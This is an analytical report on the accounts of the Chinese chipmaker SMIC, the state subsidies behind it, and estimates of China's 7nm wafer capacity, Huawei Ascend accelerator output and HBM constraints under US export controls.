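Depreciation explains most of the difference between SMIC's cash flow and its profit. In the first half of 2026, depreciation and amortisation came to $2.3 billion, or 42% of revenue. These charges used no cash, because SMIC had paid for the machines earlier.

SMIC's EBITDA was $3.54 billion. Depreciation and amortisation equalled 65% of that, and profit after interest and tax was $964 million. Outside investors in SMIC's subsidiaries were entitled to $287 million of this, which left $677 million for SMIC's own shareholders.

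SMIC's depreciation and amortisation continued to grow, rising 32% from the first half of 2025, faster than revenue, because fabs it had paid for in earlier years were coming into use. In November SMIC said it aimed to keep EBITDA stable, describing EBITDA as its capacity to generate operating cash. EBITDA is a sensible measure of whether SMIC can pay its bills, but it leaves out the cost of the machines, so it can't be used to judge whether the fabs were worth building.

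### How state support reaches the accounts

Equity in subsidiaries is probably the most valuable channel of state support. Outside investors' stakes in SMIC's subsidiaries, reported as non-controlling interests, were $12.7 billion in June 2026, a third of SMIC's total equity of $37.9 billion. They had been $14.1 billion in March, before SMIC swapped its own shares for the outside stakes in SMNC. Non-controlling interests include retained profits as well as the money investors paid in, and some of the investors may not be state bodies.

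These investors are also patient. They were entitled to $287 million of profit in the first half of 2026, but SMIC's subsidiaries paid them nothing, compared with $2 million in the same period of 2025.

SMIC's own shareholders accept similar terms. The company has $7.5 billion of retained earnings but pays no dividend. Private investors also buy growing companies that pay no dividends, so this isn't necessarily a subsidy. But an owner that needed income would have pressed SMIC to build more slowly.

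Bank loans are slightly larger but probably contain much less subsidy. SMIC owed banks $14 billion in June 2026. Nearly all of it was in yuan, at an average interest rate of 1.79%, and almost half was due after more than five years. That rate is well below China's benchmark for one-year bank loans, which was 3% in late 2025.

It is hard to judge how much of that is state favour. Large companies with sound finances often borrow below the benchmark, and SMIC had almost as much in cash and deposits as it owed. It earned $132 million in interest during the half-year and paid its banks $114 million. SMIC itself, rather than the state, guarantees $6.7 billion of the loans within its group.

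Tax relief is harder to see because it takes the form of tax that SMIC doesn't pay. China's standard corporate tax rate is 25%, but some of SMIC's subsidiaries pay 15% as high-tech companies. A 2020 State Council policy exempts qualifying fabs at 28nm and below for up to ten years. SMIC's tax expense was $101 million in the first half of 2026, or 9.5% of its pre-tax profit. At 25%, and leaving out its share of associates' profits, it would have been about $217 million. Not all of the difference is tax relief, since past losses can also reduce a tax bill.

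Grants are the most visible form of state support. SMIC booked $154 million of government funding as income in the first half of 2026, down from $174 million a year earlier. The 2026 amount was equal to 5% of what SMIC paid for plant and equipment and 20% of its operating profit, compared with 38% of operating profit in the first half of 2025. SMIC treats only $20 million of the 2026 grants as non-recurring, so its profit adjusted for one-off items still includes most of them.

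### How large is the subsidy?

The best-known independent estimate covers only 2014 to 2018. It comes from a December 2019 study of 21 large chip companies by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The OECD added up grants and tax concessions, then estimated the benefit of getting loans and equity on better-than-market terms. To do this, it compared the interest rates on loans with what a similar borrower would pay, and each company's returns with what an ordinary investor would require. Support for the 21 companies came to more than $50 billion. For SMIC and another Chinese group, Tsinghua Unigroup, it exceeded 30% of revenue.

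A rough calculation in the same spirit gives a lower figure for SMIC in the first half of 2026.

| Channel | Assumption | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | As SMIC booked them | 154 |
| Tax relief | Standard rate of 25% | 116 |
| Cheap loans | Benchmark rate of 3% | 77 |
| Patient equity in subsidiaries | Investors would otherwise want 10% a year on about $14 billion | 413 |
| **Total** | | **760** |

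That is about 14% of revenue, but the estimate is sensitive to the last assumption. If investors would accept 7%, the total falls to about $550 million, or 10% of revenue. The estimate also omits support that doesn't appear in SMIC's accounts, such as cheap land, and covers less of SMIC's equity than the OECD's method would. The fall from 30% is therefore only suggestive, although a tripling of revenue would be expected to lower the share.

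The equity line may also be too high because it counts only the subsidiaries' profits, while the funds also expect to gain when they sell their stakes. The sellers of the SMNC stakes, for example, got about twice book value. A fund that sells at such a price has given up little, and some of the cost passes to SMIC's other shareholders.

### Are the fabs a waste of money?

Critics of China's chip spending say it wastes money, creates more capacity than the market needs, and lets Chinese firms undercut rivals that have to earn a normal return.

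The evidence for waste comes mostly from outside SMIC. Wuhan Hongxin, a 128 billion yuan project backed by a district government, collapsed in 2020 and 2021 without producing chips for customers. The Big Fund's corruption cases are another reason to doubt that officials always chose projects on merit.

SMIC shows little sign of overcapacity at the moment. Its fabs ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, and 凤凰网 estimates that its average revenue per wafer was 11% higher than a year earlier. A company with too many fabs would normally have to cut prices to fill them. The state-run Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) points to the same pattern of rising prices, margins and volumes at Hua Hong, another large Chinese foundry.

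But some of this demand may be temporary, so full fabs during a boom don't show that SMIC could keep them full in a downturn. SMIC says that some customers were building up inventory because they feared shortages. It also warns investors that the rush into chipmaking could lead to "structural oversupply".

US sanctions have probably also helped to fill SMIC's fabs. Customers in China supplied 90.8% of its revenue in the third quarter, up from 86.2% a year earlier. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, cites industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whatever Washington does. The article also appeared in the state-run Global Times, which may explain its optimism, but the reasoning is plausible because Chinese firms that have seen others lose access to foreign suppliers have good reason to pay for a local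 one.

The strongest charge is that state support distorts competition, and the high utilisation of SMIC's fabs doesn't refute it. SMIC's return on equity was 3.1% in the first half of 2026, or 2% without one-off items. A competitor whose investors wanted 10% a year could not have justified building the same fabs. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative concluded that China's support for older-generation chips unfairly burdened American commerce. It announced a new tariff on Chinese chips, set at zero until June 2027.

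Defenders of China's support for SMIC reply, with some justification, that other governments subsidise chipmaking too. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, and in 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel. American fabs can also claim a tax credit, now worth 35% of what they invest. If SMIC could claim that credit on its $3.4 billion of capex in the first half of 2026, it would receive about $1.2 billion, more than the rough estimate of all its Chinese support.

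This comparison somewhat understates SMIC's dependence on the state. The US credit applies only to projects that begin construction by the end of 2026, while Chinese state funds have backed SMIC's fabs for over a decade and accepted low profits. Those long-term, low-profit terms are more unusual than the amount of support SMIC receives in any one year.

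## What does the money mean for China's supply of AI chips?

Beijing probably accepts low returns from SMIC partly because it wants a domestic supply of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Only a small part of SMIC can make them, because they need its most advanced, 7nm-class production lines. Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026) says these lines are run by SMSC, the Shanghai subsidiary that raised $7.8 billion in December 2025. SMIC has three versions of the 7nm-class process, N+1, N+2 and N+3, and each fits transistors more densely than the last.

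Huawei, the main customer, designs the Ascend accelerators and the Kirin chips in its own phones, and SMIC makes both. Cambricon, a smaller designer of accelerators, competes for the same production lines. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) say that SMIC's 7nm capacity is a more immediate constraint on China than chip design.

SMIC doesn't publish its 7nm output, and its profits are a poor guide to it. The company credits much of its 2026 growth to AI, but in November its co-chief executive Zhao Haijun listed the AI-related products as specialty memory, controllers and BCD chips, which mostly manage power, as Ma reported. These work alongside accelerators in a server, and foundries usually make them at older nodes. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) lists five categories of SMIC's revenue, from smartphones to cars,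 and none is AI or data centres. So SMIC's results show that the AI boom is helping to fill its older fabs, but not how many accelerators it makes or whether it earns anything on them.

### From capital to accelerators

The machines that a foundry buys limit how many wafers (discs of silicon) it can process each month. It prints many copies of a chip on each wafer and cuts them apart into dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. A packaging plant then joins the working dies to memory to make an accelerator. The best accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. Leaving memory aside, the sum is:

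accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per accelerator

Huawei's main accelerator for 2026, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. About 143 dies of that size fit on a standard 300 mm wafer.

Yield is harder to pin down, because SMIC doesn't publish it. Epoch AI works through an example in which 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips are good. If defects fall randomly across the wafer, yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. A 70% yield on the phone chip implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and the same density gives a yield of about 35% for a 400 mm² die. A line that processes 1,000 wafers a month, or 12,000 a year, would then supply

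12,000 × 143 × 0.35 ÷ 2 ≈ 300,000 accelerators a year.

The next table shows how far the answer moves with the yield.

| Yield | 5,000 wafers a month | 10,000 wafers a month | 20,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 million | 1.7 million | 3.4 million |
| 35% | 1.5 million | 3.0 million | 6.0 million |
| 50% | 2.1 million | 4.3 million | 8.6 million |
| 70% | 3.0 million | 6.0 million | 12.0 million |

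The 20% row matches the yield that Tom's Hardware reported for Cambricon's chips at SMIC. Raising the yield from 20% to 50% multiplies output by 2.5 without any new machines. All the figures are somewhat high because packaging destroys some good dies. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages survive.

Huawei probably made its dies smaller to get more working accelerators from each wafer. Its previous accelerator, the 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each. At the same defect density, only 18% of those dies would work, and a wafer would yield about seven accelerators, compared with 25 for the 950. However, each 950 has less silicon to compute with.

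SMSC's 2018 plan implied a cost of about $290,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity. A 7nm line costs more because each wafer passes through the machines more times. But even at three times that cost, $7.8 billion would pay for capacity of about 9,000 wafers a month, enough for 2.7 million Ascend 950s a year at a 35% yield. SMSC won't spend all of the money on capacity, but the estimate suggests that capital isn't China's scarcest input for making AI chips.

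### How many 7nm wafers can SMIC make?

The estimates differ by more than a factor of two. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025. It forecasts 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls the estimate conservative.

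Later reports suggest it was too high. In February 2026 unnamed sources told Nikkei that all of China made fewer than 20,000 wafers at this level, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Tom's Hardware treats the Nikkei figures as monthly and adds a UBS estimate of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for all Chinese lines at 28nm and below. The UBS estimate looks low for a country building so much 28nm capacity, but it also suggests that the original figure was too high. Part of the gap may be the difference between machines installed and wafers produced.

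Which figure is right matters a great deal for Huawei. At a 35% yield, and allowing for packaging losses, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would need about 4,500 wafers a month. Thirty million phone chips would need about 7,800 more. If SMIC has 45,000 wafers a month, it can easily supply both, and Patel and colleagues were right that SMIC is no longer the bottleneck. If it has fewer than 20,000, Huawei alone would take more than half, and other designers would have to compete for the rest. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that competition for N+2 wafers could sharply limit Cambricon's reported plan to more than triple its output in 2026.

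New capacity also takes a long time to produce accelerators. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar nodes. At that pace, a wafer SMIC started in May 2026 would become an accelerator in 2027.

### How many Ascends does Huawei make?

Most published figures for Huawei's output are forecasts from 2025. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026 (Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). In December, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, gave a median and a high scenario. The newest estimate is from Epoch AI.

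| Estimate | Date | Basis | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | Official statement on all Chinese AI chips | 200,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Supply of dies and HBM | 805,000 | About 300,000, on Chinese HBM alone |
| Bloomberg | September 2025 | Unnamed source | – | 600,000 (910C only) |
| McGuire | December 2025 | Scenarios built on public estimates | 400,000–800,000 | 1–2 million |
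| Epoch AI | 2026 | Model of each source of memory | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The Commerce Department's figure for 2025 now looks far too low. It may have left out accelerators with foreign dies, which were common. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls and was still using them in 2025. Their estimate of 805,000 agrees with Epoch AI's, but the two aren't fully independent because Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for some of its data.

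Patel and colleagues wrongly expected output to fall in 2026 once Huawei ran out of foreign HBM, and dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading AI models. Huawei used slower memory in one version of the new chip, the 950PR, which it designed for the stage at which a model processes its prompt. That stage needs less memory bandwidth than generating the answer. RTHK (2026) reported in March that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PRs during the year.

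| Ascend chips in 2026 | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

This is Epoch AI's median estimate, and Epoch says the exact mix is uncertain. The smuggling figures are the most speculative. But the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to what Patel and colleagues had predicted, so they were about right on the memory shortage but underestimated Huawei's ability to design around it.

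Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, whose 2026 output Epoch AI estimates at 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which began shipping in 2022, and that Nvidia's is equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the most favourable end of the range. The real percentage is probably lower, because these figures are based on the chips' specifications and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

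### What money can't readily buy

Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest details on a chip, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC instead uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and builds up each fine pattern in several passes. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone chip and measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre on SMIC's N+3 process, slightly more than on TSMC's N6, an older process that does use EUV. However, SMIC needs more masks and more precise alignment to reach this density, which raises its costs and gives it more chances to ruin a wafer.

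SMIC can make denser chips without EUV, but each step is harder. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used in Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a lead of roughly two to one through 2030, because it doubts that Chinese firms will have their own advanced lithography machines before then.

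Money is more useful for buying other tools. Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that China could still import an ASML DUV machine capable of 7nm work, even for certain SMIC sites. When the US tightens its rules, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, and Chinese fabs use the gap to order years' worth of equipment. But stockpiled machines need spare parts and maintenance, and the 2022 US rules keep American engineers out of China's advanced fabs. TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (January 2026) still described equipment as a tight limit on expansion at 14nm and below.

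High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit on Huawei's AI chip production in 2026. The US announced controls on HBM in December 2024, and Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in the month before they took effect, according to Patel and colleagues. Chinese firms accumulated about 13 million stacks in total. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year and then depend on smuggling and on two Chinese makers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC.

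SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that Chinese HBM alone would support about one million H100-equivalents from Huawei in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times as much foreign HBM as Huawei gets domestically would cost more than $40 billion that year, which Epoch AI considers implausible, and would still leave Huawei at about 11% of Nvidia's output.

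### Where state capital is going instead

The Big Fund's third phase has invested in easing several of these bottlenecks. It put $2 billion into CXMT, according to Patel and colleagues, slightly more than the $1.8 billion it agreed to put into SMSC. Since the shortage of HBM limits Huawei more than the shortage of wafers does, the CXMT investment may well lead to more accelerators per dollar.

Its known equipment deals are smaller. In September 2025 one of its partnerships agreed to invest up to 450 million yuan (about $63 million) in a subsidiary of the toolmaker Piotech that makes bonding machines, which join chips or wafers in a stack. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic in its accelerators from 2030 to make up for SMIC's lower density, and Epoch AI notes that export controls don't cover most of the bonding tools this requires. Shanghai is also funding equipment. Its second chip fund,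 another investor in SMSC, raised its capital by two thirds to 24 billion yuan in late 2025, and TrendForce's *Over CNY 10 Billion is Poured into China’s Integrated Circuit Sector* (2025) lists advanced processes, materials and critical equipment as the fund's priorities.

The fund also backs SMIC's competitors, and much of its money has little to do with AI. In October 2026 a Big Fund III partnership took 15% of a Hua Hong fab company in Wuxi that has a registered capital of $4.17 billion, according to 每日经济新闻's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026). That fab will make specialty chips, a category that includes power management chips, so it will not add to the supply of AI accelerators.

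Hua Hong may still become a second source of 7nm chips. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* puts Hua Hong's likely output at several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Even a small second line matters, because 3,000 wafers a month at a 35% yield would be enough for 900,000 Ascend 950s a year.

Ahmad and Wagner write, without naming a source, that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to. If they are right, the government has made SMIC license its most valuable technology to its main domestic rival, which would be stronger evidence of state control than anything in SMIC's filings. The licensing would also make sanctions on SMIC alone less effective.

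Huawei is also building fabs. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to Patel and colleagues. They thought the fabs they linked to Huawei could together outproduce SMIC by 2026, but the low national figures reported in February make that unlikely.

### Do the controls cap output whatever Beijing spends?

McGuire argues that they do, and that Washington should keep them. In his high scenario, Huawei makes two million accelerators in 2026 and four million in 2027, yet its computing power falls from 4% of Nvidia's to 2% because Nvidia is improving its chips and raising its output. Even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave its computing power below half of Nvidia's. His forecast has held up well so far. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 is in the middle of his range for the number of chips and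 gives almost the same share of computing power. In September, Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei had admitted it couldn't meet demand.

The opposing view is that the controls made China's spending worthwhile by giving its chipmakers customers who used to buy from Nvidia, and that domestic supply will catch up. Good evidence supports the claim about customers. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, describes a captive market that lets SMIC charge more. Nvidia's chief executive has said that its share in China has fallen to zero. RTHK reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order Huawei's Ascend 950PR after successful tests, partly because it works better with Nvidia's software than earlier Ascend chips. Huawei's Eric Xu claims that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*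 (2026), although Huawei compiled the figures itself.

US controls and Beijing's own import restrictions both helped create this market. In December 2025, Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but McGuire points out that Beijing had blocked imports of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20. He thinks the block was a bargaining tactic, but it also protected Huawei's sales, and Beijing could keep protecting them if the US dropped its controls.

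The evidence that supply will catch up is weaker. Output is growing, and Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026) reported that Huawei now plans to release its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early. Epoch AI's projections use the older date, so they may be slightly too low for the next two years, though an earlier launch doesn't increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Beijing's reported targets are far more ambitious, at 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030, but meeting them depends on equipment China may not be able to get.

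Epoch AI also worked out an optimistic case for 2030, in which China's memory makers expand their HBM capacity 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, at least 13 times its 2026 output. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

The controls therefore seem very likely to keep Huawei far behind Nvidia until at least 2030, however much Beijing spends. They are much less likely to stop China's own supply from growing several times over, and state money can speed up that growth, above all by expanding HBM production. Ahmad and Wagner argue that domestic chips could matter strategically without matching TSMC's, if they are good enough for phones, running AI models and security-sensitive work.
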